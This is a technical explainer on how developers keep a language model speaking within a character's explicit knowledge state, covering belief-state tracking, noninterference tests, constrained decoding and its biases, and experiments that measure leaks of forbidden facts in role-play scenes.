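# Keeping a language model within an explicit record of what it is supposed to know

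## What a knowledge state is and where it can be enforced

A knowledge state is an explicit record of what a speaker knows and believes at a given point in a conversation. Developers use such records to limit a language model's output when the model has to speak as someone who knows less, such as a character in a game, a pupil, a patient for medical students to interview, or a forecaster in an earlier year. Maintaining the record is fairly easy, but keeping the output within it is harder because of how a model produces text.

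A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Its input is the prompt, which contains the instructions, any description of the scene, and the conversation so far. The model uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the text ends with "The key is in the", the token "drawer" might get a probability of 0.6 and "tin" 0.3. The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of text. Nothing in this procedure separates what the speaker knows from other information, so a sentence about a tin makes "tin" more probable even when the speaker isn't supposed to know about it.

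### The record and its update

The knowledge state at turn t, Kₜ, is the set of statements that the speaker holds true at that turn. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for updating a state as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where sₜ₋₁ is the previous state and xₜ is the latest input. For a knowledge state, the rule becomes Kₜ = f(Kₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ contains only what the speaker perceives or hears at turn t. The simplest f adds these statements to the set and deletes any older ones that they contradict. Events that the speaker misses change the world but not Kₜ, so Kₜ can contain statements that are out of date. It can also contain statements that were never true, if somebody lied to the speaker.

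The rule can also take the strength of evidence into account. In *Toward Characters Who Observe, Tell, Misremember, and Lie* (Ryan, Summerville and colleagues, 2015), each belief of a game character has a strength, which is the sum of the evidence for it. In their example, Jack has seen several times that Jill has long hair. When a man he barely knows mentions that her hair is short, Jack keeps his belief but stores the rival one. When his wife tells him the same thing, the rival belief becomes stronger than the old one and replaces it.

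The simple rule is enough for most purposes. The example here is a scene with two people, Ilan and Mara. The model writes Ilan's lines, and its prompt contains the whole scene. The table assumes that Ilan answers honestly.

| Turn | Event | Kₜ: Ilan's belief about the key | What the model has in its prompt | Allowed answers to "Where is the key?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilan watches Mara put the key in a drawer, then leaves. | It is in the drawer. | It is in the drawer. | "In the drawer." |
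| 2 | Mara moves the key to a tin while Ilan is away. | It is in the drawer (now false). | It was in the drawer and is now in the tin. | "In the drawer", if someone telephones him. |
| 3 | Ilan returns and a visitor asks him where the key is. | It is in the drawer (still false). | The same as at turn 2. | "In the drawer", or "In the drawer, last time I looked." |
| 4 | Mara tells Ilan that the key is in the tin. | It is in the tin and used to be in the drawer. | The same, plus Mara's remark. | "In the tin." |

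At turns 2 and 3, the key's new place is a forbidden fact, meaning one that is available to the model but absent from the knowledge state. An output that depends on a forbidden fact is a leak. "In the tin" is therefore a leak at turns 2 and 3, but at turn 4 it is correct and "In the drawer" is wrong. A fixed list of banned words cannot replace a knowledge state, because what the model is supposed to know changes during the conversation.

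### Older systems that kept such a record

The practice of updating a record turn by turn comes largely from work on task dialogue systems, which do things like find restaurants or read out bus times. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a component that estimates the user's goal from everything said so far. In its example, a caller asks for "the north uh area", and the speech component gives North African food a higher score than the north of town. The caller then asks for a cheap place in the north, and later for something similar in the south. The area in the record should then change from north to south, while the price stays the same. Because mishearings are common, such systems kept a probability for every possible state and updated these probabilities with each observation. *Incremental LSTM-based Dialog State Tracker* (2015)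 calls this distribution the belief state, which is its usual name.

Games added a second record, of what each character knows, separate from the world state, which holds what is actually true. *Memory and Knowledge for Characters* (2019), an essay on game design, observes that the second record is the harder one to track. Without it, as Ryan and colleagues complained, characters in one area react to what the player did in another before word could have reached them. Their design, for a simulated town of about 200 people, stores the source and time of every piece of evidence. When a townsperson talks, the program picks the content from that person's beliefs or makes up a lie at random.

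The learner model comes from tutoring software. One common kind stores the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill and updates it after every right or wrong answer. Another, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, treats a pupil's state as a subset of the concepts in a subject and uses prerequisites to rule some subsets out. For example, it is implausible that a pupil can do long division but cannot subtract. Formal specifications of simulated learners have to respect such dependencies.

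In the dialogue systems and the simulated town, the program acted from the record. Dokme and Heck (2026) point out in *Lost with a Map* that classical dialogue systems updated an explicit belief state before they searched a database or replied, whereas a general language model can act directly from the dialogue history. A developer can still keep Kₜ beside the model, but the next token also depends on the weights and the whole prompt, which at turn 4 still contains the sentence about the drawer.

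### Excess knowledge, tracking and compliance

The information a model has but the speaker lacks comes from two places, the prompt and training. In the example, the prompt contains the sentence about the tin, which a developer can find and delete. Facts learned in training are held in the weights. If a model has to reason as a forecaster in 2015, the outcome of the 2016 American election is in its weights and not in the prompt, so the developer has no sentence to delete.

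Some leaks depend on both the prompt and the model's training. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) opens with a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When asked what they said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse. The model got the sentence from the prompt and its ability to understand Spanish from training. A developer can stop this leak just by removing the sentence from the prompt.

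Keeping a model within a knowledge state also requires two different skills. Tracking is stating correctly what the knowledge state contains, such as answering no when asked whether Ilan knows that the key has moved. Compliance is producing output that stays within the knowledge state. Models often track correctly without complying. Zhang asked each model the question about the character's perception in a separate call. Ten of 11 models with downloadable weights answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes with a foreign language, yet they leaked about as much on the scenes they answered correctly as on the whole set. In one reply the character complains "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then adds that it was something about the parking lot. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked on the same kind of scene, so language models do not necessarily have this gap between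 tracking and compliance.

A similar gap appears when a model only has to predict what a person in a story will do. The benchmark *SimpleToM* (2024) asks what a character is aware of and then asks questions that depend on the answer. Models of that time were much better at the first part. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran the benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model recognised the character's mental state in 99.4% of cases but predicted the resulting behaviour in only 28.9%. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The much lower score suggests that the fact hidden from the character was biasing the model towards the wrong answer. Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised the score to 63.2%, so much of the failure was not simply an inability to reason about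 the character.

Tracking can fail as well, especially in older models. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models a description of three figures standing on a line and swapping places up to ten times, then asked which side of one figure another was on. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swap and 54% after one, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o was still right 100% of the time after ten swaps. Llama3-70B was right 52% of the time after ten swaps when it answered directly and 84% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

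Mozer and colleagues explain why writing things down should help. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, information passes upwards through a stack of layers. Each update of a state has to happen higher in the stack than the one before, so the model eventually runs out of layers. Text that the model has written enters again at the bottom. Yet a written record does not guarantee compliance either. In a guessing game that they reproduce, a version of Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that the secret number was 42, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. If a developer keeps Kₜ in ordinary software, the model does not have to track it, but the developer still has to make the model comply with it and needs a way to check whether it does.

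### A strict test

Computer security has a suitable standard, called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, removing all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must not change the output that any user in the second group gets.

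A language model's output varies from run to run even when nothing has changed, so a comparison of single outputs is no use. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, set out, each reply is a sample from a distribution that depends on the whole conversation up to that point. The comparison has to be between distributions. For a speaker with knowledge state Kₜ, and for any two versions s and s′ of the forbidden fact, the test is

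P(reply | Kₜ, s) = P(reply | Kₜ, s′) for every possible reply.

The example scene can have two versions, one with the key in the tin and one with the key in Mara's coat pocket. Ilan's knowledge state at turn 3 is the same in both, so each answer he might give must have the same probability in both.

This requires much more than keeping Ilan from mentioning the tin. Suppose he answers "In the drawer" 95 times out of 100 when the key is there, but only 60 times out of 100 when Mara has moved it, and otherwise says "I'm not sure." He never states the forbidden fact, but his hesitation gives information about it. Actions can also reveal a fact. Zhang had characters choose between two places to search, and in four models, when the hidden fact was switched from the second place to the first, characters chose the first place 49 to 63 percentage points more often.

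The test also deals with guesses. Ilan might say "Maybe it's in the tin" by luck, and nobody could tell from that one reply whether he had guessed. Zhang's experiments therefore use twin scenes that differ only in the hidden fact. They measure net use, which is the share of replies that name the scene's own hidden fact minus the share that name the twin's, so that lucky guesses cancel out. If 70% name their own and 5% name the twin's, net use is 65 percentage points. Net use only approximates the strict test. It counts named objects and places, so it would miss a change in Ilan's hesitation, and it cannot show which replies leaked.

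Holding Kₜ fixed takes care. If Mara leaves the key in a glass jar on the table, Ilan sees it when he comes in, and the two versions no longer share a knowledge state. Inference is harder to handle, and Goguen and Meseguer left it outside their definition. If Ilan opens the drawer and finds it empty, he can conclude that someone has moved the key, though nobody told him. If the record omits such conclusions, sound reasoning will look like a leak.

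A model can also pass the test by answering "I don't know" to everything, because its output distribution is then the same whatever the forbidden fact is. Any count of leaks should therefore be reported with permitted use, which is how often the model uses facts that the knowledge state allows. For example, when Zhang had the model Qwen3.8-27B filter scenes for itself, it reduced a Japanese remark to a report that someone had said something in Japanese, even for characters who understood Japanese. Its permitted use in those scenes fell from 86% to zero.

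### Points of enforcement

Developers can act on the limit at several points, from the model's first training to the finished reply:

- They can train a model from the start on text that lacks the forbidden facts, for instance text written before a chosen date.
- Further training adjusts the weights of an existing model, using examples of speakers who keep within what they know.
- With input filtering, a program removes forbidden facts before the text reaches the model that writes the reply, for example by reading tags that mark who can perceive each event.
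- An instruction puts the limit into the prompt in words, such as "Ilan knows only what he has seen and heard".
- The model can write a record of its own, listing what the speaker knows before it answers from that list.
- A decoding mask sets to zero, at each step of generation, the probability of every token that would break a formal rule.
- A second program or model can check the finished reply and reject it if it finds a leak.

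Input filtering passes the strict test for facts in the prompt because, if the tin version and the pocket version reach the model as the same text, the distribution of replies is the same. This holds only if the record of who perceived what is correct. Filtering the input does not remove knowledge the model gained in training. Leaving the facts out of the training text prevents the model from learning them, provided that no trace of them remains there.

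An instruction tries to weaken the forbidden fact's effect but leaves the fact available to the model. A carelessly worded one ("Ilan does not know that the key is in the tin") adds the fact to a prompt that might otherwise have lacked it. Further training on good examples also leaves the fact available, and it may work no better than a few words in the prompt. In the story test of Saxena and colleagues, briefly training a small set of added weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 37.1%. The reminder gave 63.2%, and the two together gave 69.7%. Improvement on one task may not carry over to another. Worked examples in the prompt raised the same model's accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy in judging that behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

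Masks and checks on the reply act on the output. They can guarantee that Ilan doesn't say "tin" at turn 3, but they can still let through a hesitation that depends on where the key is.

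## What constrained decoding can guarantee

Constrained decoding changes how a program draws each token without changing the model's weights or prompt. Developers mostly use it to produce output that other software can read, such as a database query or a record in JSON, a common data format. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) notes that it is widely used for commercial models, including those OpenAI offers to developers. If a program can check a rule, constrained decoding can guarantee that no finished reply breaks it. A knowledge state is harder to protect this way because the rule can only apply to a reply's text, and a reply leaks when it depends on information outside that state.

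### The algorithm

The method needs a checker, a program that looks at an unfinished reply (a prefix) and decides whether any continuation would make it legal. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the prefix.
2. The checker tries each candidate token at the end of the prefix and tests whether the longer prefix still has a legal completion.
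3. The program sets the probability of every token that fails this test to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalising.
5. It draws a token, appends it to the prefix and starts again. The token that ends the reply is legal only if the finished text obeys the rule.

At each step, masking gives every illegal token probability 0 and every legal token t probability q(t) = p(t) / Z, where p(t) is the model's probability for t before masking and Z is the sum of p over all legal tokens.

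*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written "1+2". The token "+" is illegal because it would complete the number 2, which is even. The token "2" is legal because the model could still write "1+221". Their checker builds a finite description of everything the prefix could become, removes whatever breaks the rule, and tests whether anything is left.

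A model's tokens often don't line up with the units a rule applies to. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this as the main source of complexity in constrained decoding systems. A decoder that bans the word "tin" has to block it even when the model writes "t" and then "in". It also has to allow "tin" as the start of "tiny", and then forbid a space or a full stop straight after it.

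### Soundness and completeness

Nagy and colleagues define two properties of a checker. It is sound if every prefix it accepts has at least one legal completion, and complete if it accepts every prefix that has one. An unsound checker wastes time by letting the model start replies that can't be legally finished, but no illegal reply gets out if the program also tests the finished text. With a complete checker and either of the two usual ways of sampling, which draw only from the most probable tokens, any legal reply that the model could have produced without the checker is at least as probable with it.

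For a speaker with a knowledge state, the final test stops every leak that the rule covers, and completeness ensures that the speaker can still say what the rule permits. A checker that rejects every sentence with the word "key" will keep Ilan from saying that the key is in the tin, but it will also keep him from saying that he last saw the key in the drawer, which he is permitted to say.

Some rules, including the grammars that define the syntax of most programming languages, allow a checker that is both sound and complete. Nagy and colleagues also enforced type safety in part of TypeScript, meaning that the program never uses, say, a piece of text where it needs a number. No checker for that rule can be both sound and complete, so they built a complete one. More generally, a rule can be easy to test on finished text even though no program can always decide whether a prefix can still satisfy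 it.

An incomplete checker, meaning one that rejects some valid programs, can make a model's code much worse. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested an existing TypeScript checker that rejects valid programs such as those that call a function before defining it. Six models wrote short programs with and without the mask, and the programs written with it passed their tests less often in nearly every setting. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. When the checker blocked a valid program that the model was likely to write, the model produced improbable text instead and sometimes ran out of time or tokens. In a separate experiment on syntax, a complete checker raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one, while incomplete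 versions lowered it by up to 97%.

### Masking compared with conditioning

Masking one token at a time generally changes the relative probabilities of legal replies, even when the checker is sound and complete. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states this formally. The obvious target is the model's own distribution over whole replies, conditioned on the rule, which means removing the illegal replies and scaling up the rest in proportion. Rejection sampling achieves this exactly by generating complete replies until one is legal.

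*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between conditioning and masking with strings of five binary digits. The rule allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 legal strings. The model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability, so conditioning on the rule gives each legal string a probability of 1/17. A mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, and each gets a probability of 1/2. After a 0, the mask allows only more zeros, so 00000 comes out half the time. The mask accounts for whether a legal completion exists but not for how probable it is.

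An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish the text within the rules. Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that this is intractable in general. Even for a rule as simple as "end at exactly the twentieth token", the sum over possible continuations can be as hard to compute as the number of solutions to a logical formula. Rules about how a reply opens are easy to handle because the program can write the opening itself.

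Approximations can still help. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate the correction from the checker's internal state, using 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar. On average, the program brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 1.25 times as long. For a single line of dialogue, rejection sampling may be good enough, since it needs 2.5 attempts on average if 40% of the model's replies are legal.

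### Lists of names and learners' vocabularies

A mask comes closest to a knowledge state when the answer has to be a name from a list. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a mask to measure how many facts a model has learned. Automatic scoring often marks a right answer wrong because the model words it differently from the answer key, for example by writing "PSG" instead of "Paris Saint-Germain FC". For each question, the program searches a database of facts for all the names that answer the same kind of question. It arranges them in a tree of tokens in which names with the same beginning share a branch. At each step, the model can choose only a token that continues a branch. A separator token lets it give several names.

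The test used 19,137 questions drawn from the database YAGO. Each model's score combined the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it gave. The mask raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3% to 46.0%, and on a harder set of questions from 8.7% to 32.0%. Part of the gain came from the list itself. For example, when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model wrote "marble" without the mask and "Tuckahoe marble", the expected answer, with it.

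A developer could fill such a tree with the names in Kₜ and rebuild it at every turn. The speaker could then never answer with a name missing from the record. The model's choice among the recorded names would still depend on the prompt and on training knowledge. An allowed name can also be wrong. In one illustration, the masked answer to a question about Lionel Messi's teams includes the Spanish national team.

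In language teaching, the record describes what the learner knows, and the model writes text for that learner. *Adaptive and Personalized Exercise Generation for Online Language Learning* (Cui and Sachan, 2023) generates sentences for learners to translate. Its knowledge state s contains, for each word w, the probability s[w] that the learner will translate w correctly. A small neural network updates s after each exercise. The difficulty of a sentence is the number of mistakes the learner is expected to make in it, which is the sum of 1 − s[w] over its words. A sentence with two words at 0.9 and one at 0.3 has a difficulty of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9.

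Cui and Sachan's generator receives the knowledge state, some words to include and a target difficulty. During decoding, it keeps several candidate sentences and adds points to those that contain the required words and come near the target difficulty. Because it scores unfinished sentences, it tended at first to put hard words too early, a problem much like masks' failure to look ahead. Cui and Sachan reduced this problem by having the generator estimate the next few words before scoring.

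They trained and tested the system on about a million exercises by 2,600 Duolingo users. On sentences absent from the training data, it missed the target difficulty by 0.60 mistakes on average. Removing either the knowledge state or the special decoding raised that to 0.68. The knowledge state mattered most for the weakest and strongest learners. In a simulation, the version without it wrote sentences up to twice as hard as requested for the weakest tenth and as little as half as hard for the strongest tenth, while the full system stayed within about 20% of the target on average. These figures all rely on the system's own estimate of what each learner knows. The method also doesn't ban unknown words. A word the learner has never seen adds at most one expected mistake, so it can appear whenever the target difficulty is high enough to allow it.

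*User Adaptive Language Learning Chatbots with a Curriculum* (Qian, Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that uses decoding to work textbook words into a conversation. At each turn, the program compares the best reply that contains a textbook word with the best reply that doesn't. It chooses the one with the textbook word unless that reply is too improbable, and it accepts less probable replies as the conversation goes on. Once the chatbot or the pupil has used a word, the program takes it off the list. In a trial with 155 eighth-grade pupils in China, the chatbot used at least one target word in 90% of conversations, and the pupils did so in 50%. The pupils took the same five-question test before and after, and corrected 39 of their 267 wrong answers. The trial had no comparison group, so some pupils may have improved just from seeing the questions twice. The list changes during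 the conversation, as a knowledge state does, but the decoder never forbids words that the pupils don't know.

### Rules about strings and rules about knowledge

A decoder rule specifies a set of strings, but a forbidden fact can affect the reply without producing any particular string, most simply through paraphrase. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that shows how little a ban on words can hide. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both labels and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from between 81.6% and 94.6% to between 76.0% and 85.8%, still well above the 50% or so expected from guessing.

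Implication is harder to catch. At turn 3 of the scene with Ilan and Mara, a ban on "tin" still lets Ilan say "Not where I left it" or "Try something with a lid". The developer can add "lid" to the list, but then Ilan can't ask for a saucepan lid. A checker that worked on meaning would need exact rules for what a sentence implies. Nagy and colleagues could write such rules for programs, and even restrict a model to programs equivalent to a given one, but everyday English has no comparable set.

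A mask can also leave the whole leak in place when every answer is legal. If a visitor asks Ilan whether the drawer is worth checking, both "yes" and "no" are acceptable from someone who last saw the key there. Even when the mask limits the reply to those two words, the model may say "no" more often if its prompt contains the sentence about the tin. A percentage forecast can likewise depend on the outcome of an election without naming the winner. Whole percentages from 0 to 100 give 101 legal answers, so a single reply can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, compared with up to one bit for a yes or no.

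### A ban that gives away the fact

Some masks reveal the fact they are supposed to hide. Suppose Mara has told Ilan only that she put the key in either the tin or the box, but the prompt also says that it is in the tin. When somebody asks Ilan where the key is, the model gives "tin" a probability of 0.6, "box" 0.1 and "I don't know" 0.3.

The developer bans the true place, which removes "tin" and leaves a total probability of 0.4. "Box" then rises to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and "I don't know" to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the key were in the box, the same rule would ban "box", so a listener who knows the rule and hears "box" can be certain that the key is in the tin.

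The table compares this rule with using no mask and with using a mask built only from Kₜ, on the assumption that the model's probabilities for "tin" and "box" would swap if the key were in the box.

| Answer | No mask, key in tin | No mask, key in box | True place banned, key in tin | True place banned, key in box | Mask from Kₜ, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tin" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
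| "Box" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Without a mask, a listener who starts with no idea and hears "tin" can be 86% sure it is true, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) is about 0.86. With the true place banned, one of the two names comes up less often, but a listener who hears it can be completely certain.

Token-by-token masking makes this worse. The 0.25 in the table applies to exact conditioning, or to masking when each answer is a single token. Suppose the model has to write "It's in the" before it names a place. This opening has a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the mask allows it because "box" would complete it legally. The mask then blocks "tin", leaving "box" as the only place, so Ilan says "It's in the box" 70% of the time and each time reveals where the key is. The listener needs one bit of information to know the place. Averaged over all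 replies, they get 0.29 bits without a mask, 0.25 with exact conditioning and 0.70 with the token-by-token mask.

Database researchers met the same problem with programs that refuse questions whose answers would expose someone's private data. Suppose three people have different salaries and the program has revealed that the highest is 50,000. Someone then asks for the higher of the first two. If the answer is also 50,000, the program can give it without revealing any one person's salary. If the answer is lower, it shows that the third person earns 50,000, so the program refuses, but the refusal shows the same thing. In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed refusing only for reasons the questioner could also work out. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that someone who has seen only the earlier questions and answers, plus the new question, must be able to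 reproduce the decision to refuse.

The equivalent for a speaker is a mask that a program computes from Kₜ without access to the forbidden fact. Ilan's record doesn't show which of the two places is right, so the mask prevents stating either one as fact, wherever the key is. This leaves only one answer in the table, so the strict test of equal probabilities holds.

The guarantee weakens when the mask allows more than one answer. Ilan knows that the key is in one of two places, and a complete checker should let him say so. "In the tin or the box" and "In the box or the tin" are both faithful to Kₜ, but a model whose prompt reveals that the key is in the tin may well put the tin first more often. A mask built from Kₜ adds no information about the forbidden fact, but it doesn't remove the information already in the model's probabilities. To pass the strict test when several answers are allowed,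 the developer would have to choose between them without using those probabilities, or keep the fact from the model.

### Effects on the quality of answers

Researchers have disagreed about whether masks also make models worse at their tasks. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the theoretical case that they can. Its example is a model that must decide whether a route exists between two points in a network, under a mask that allows only "0" or "1" as the whole output. The model has to answer in one token, after a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The paper proves that no such model can solve this problem for networks of every size, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. The limit disappears if the model can write out intermediate steps. The proof covers only rules that allow a finite number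 of outputs.

Their remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only between two markers around the answer. On mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% right with a mask on everything, 29% with free reasoning and no mask, and 38% with free reasoning and a masked answer. In eight of nine models, masking everything did at least as well as answering with neither a mask nor reasoning, and in the other it was one percentage point worse. In these tests, then, the loss in accuracy came mostly from the missing reasoning rather than from the mask itself.

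Nguyen and colleagues argue that masks do no harm in a fair comparison. If the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the rule allows the correct answer, the probability of that answer under the mask is its unmasked probability divided by Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T, where each Z is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens at one step. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. In their tests of eleven models, the masked versions matched or beat the unmasked ones when the prompt and format were the same.

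The size of the gain depended on how tightly the rule constrained the answer. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% without a mask, the same with a mask that enforced only the format, and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. Some other gains reflect strict scoring, which, for example, counted a correct JSON answer as wrong if the model wrapped it in the marks that usually surround code.

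The two positions are compatible. Both allow free reasoning followed by a masked answer, and the proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't cover a mask that cuts off the reasoning or excludes the right answer. The TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested did exclude right answers, and accuracy fell. The evidence supports masking only the final answer, with a checker that doesn't exclude right answers.

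The proof is less useful to a developer who wants to limit what a speaker knows. It applies to every legal string, good or bad, which is why "box" could go from 0.1 to 0.7 in the example. Reasoning without a mask is also a problem, because the model can write "the key is in the tin, but Ilan doesn't know that" and then produce a legal answer that depends on that fact. If the developer masks the reasoning as well, the model may lose the steps it needs to work out what Ilan would say.

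## Experiments with forbidden facts in the prompt

A decoding mask acts only after the forbidden fact has affected the model's probabilities. The most detailed measurements of that effect come from Zhang, who built 480 short scenes. In each scene, the prompt contains a fact that the character cannot know and states that limit, for example by marking a remark as inaudible to the character. The model must then speak as that character. The main experiments used 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion weights each. Zhang also ran parts of them on six proprietary models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model.

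### Twin scenes and net use

One scene features Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented town. In its only event, Alex says "The glove is in the church", a remark the scene data mark as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location. The twin scene is identical except that Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. Playing Mira, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, answered "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church" in the first scene and reported the broom and the stairwell in the twin. In a separate call, Zhang asked the same model whether Mira had heard the remark, and it answered no for both scenes.

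To calculate net use, a scoring program gives each reply the value D = I(target) − I(foil). I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place in the scene's own fact, the target, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) works the same way for the twin's fact, the foil. Net use is the average of D over both twins, in percentage points.

Suppose a model takes its answer from the prompt in 60 of every 100 replies and guesses "church" in another ten, whatever the prompt contains. When the glove is in the church, the ten guesses also name the target, so 70 replies name the target, none names the foil, and D is 70. When the broom is in the stairwell, the ten guesses name the foil, so D is 60 − 10, or 50. The average is 60, the share of replies that used the prompt. A model that made the same guesses but ignored the hidden fact would score 10 in one scene and −10 in the other, for an average of zero.

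The program recognises 12 objects and 12 places, with their synonyms. Two people labelled 790 replies without seeing its results, and they agreed with the program on 773 of the 782 they could classify. Zhang also replaced the hidden remark with noise of the same form, and only 0.3% of replies then named the target. Each scene has a control version in which the character can perceive the event, to test permitted use.

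### Speech a character cannot understand or hear

Study 1 uses three characters from a role-playing game. The prompt contains a character sheet and a JSON record of what people said and which languages the character speaks. One remark is hidden from the character, because it is either in a language the character doesn't speak (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English but marked as inaudible. A companion who missed the remark then asks the character about it.

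Averaged over the 11 models, net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. No model scored below 45 points in either condition. Tracking failures explain little of the result for speech the character could not understand, since net use was 68.4 points when the model had tracked correctly. They explain more of the result for speech the character could not hear. Phi-4 recognised that the character could not hear in only 34% of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%, while the other nine models did so in at least 87%.

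Net use also varied with the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. A stricter scoring rule, which counts a leak only if the reply names both the object and the place, gave 47.8 points for foreign speech and 54.5 for inaudible speech.

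Larger models in the same family were often worse. With foreign speech, net use in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 13.9 points in a model with 0.8 billion weights to 82.7 in one with 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family it rose from 12.8 in the smallest model to 69.7 in the 12-billion version, then fell to 45.7 in the 31-billion version. Part of the rise may come from better comprehension, because a model that can hardly read Chinese cannot pass on much of a Chinese remark.

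### The wording of the limit

Study 1 states the character's limit in five ways. The table gives the average net use for each.

| Limit | How the prompt states it | Net use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot understand | A list of the languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| Cannot understand | A flag on the remark: not understood | 45.1 |
| Cannot understand | The list, plus a sentence saying that the character does not speak the language | 34.0 |
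| Cannot hear | A flag on the remark: not audible | 72.2 |
| Cannot hear | The flag, plus a sentence in the scene saying that the character cannot hear | 46.4 |

If the prompt only lists the languages a character knows, the model has to infer from the absence of Spanish that the character doesn't understand it. Stating this outright reduced leaks, but even then only three of the 11 models fell below 20 points for foreign speech, and six stayed between 39 and 69. In about 5% of replies, the character denied understanding the remark but used its content anyway.

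The table also shows that comparing kinds of limit can mislead, because the result depends on how the prompt states each one. When the prompt flagged both, inaudible speech leaked 27.1 points more than foreign speech. When the prompt described the inaudibility in a sentence but gave only a list of languages for the foreign speech, foreign speech leaked 20.3 points more.

General instructions had uneven effects. Zhang used a system prompt (the opening instructions a developer gives a model) to tell three models to preserve the knowledge limits visible in the scene. This roughly halved net use in Gemma-4-31B, from 45.5 to 23.1 points, and in Qwen3.8-27B, from 49.6 to 23.0. In Qwen3.5-9B, net use barely changed, at 84.7 points against 83.9. In another test, the rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered average net use by about 20 points, but it also lowered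 permitted use by nine. Worked examples in the prompt reduced net use more, by 40.4 points in the four models that received them.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

Study 2 tests whether the failure occurs only with speech. Each scene contains one event: a remark the character cannot hear, a remark in a foreign language, an action the character cannot see, or a private message to someone else. Zhang first ran 96 scenes, then repeated the test on 96 new ones with invented characters whom no model could have learned about in training.

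In the new scenes, net use averaged 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for foreign speech. Models differed widely. Mistral-Small-24B hardly ever used foreign speech but repeated unheard remarks and private messages in most replies. Gemma-4-12B's net use was 79 points for private messages and 24 for hidden actions.

The wording of the limit mattered here too. Some prompts replaced the flag on the event with a list of the people who perceived it, which is a natural way to store access in a game. Net use was 18 to 33 points higher with the list than with the flag for speech and actions, but only 3 points higher for private messages. Adding a written rule to the flag lowered net use by about 38 points for unheard speech and private messages, 18 for hidden actions, and only 4 for foreign speech. In a test with six models, this rule did not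 reduce permitted use, and for actions permitted use rose from 79.3% to 96.6%. A rule therefore does not always make a character less informative, although the one in the previous test did.

In Zhang's test of four models, forbidden facts did not lose their influence after a few more exchanges. Zhang inserted two or four neutral exchanges between the event and the question, with the event still in the prompt. Net use of unheard speech barely changed, from 69.1 points with no delay to 71.1 after four exchanges, and net use of foreign speech rose from 42.6 to 58.2. The test doesn't show what happens after hundreds of exchanges.

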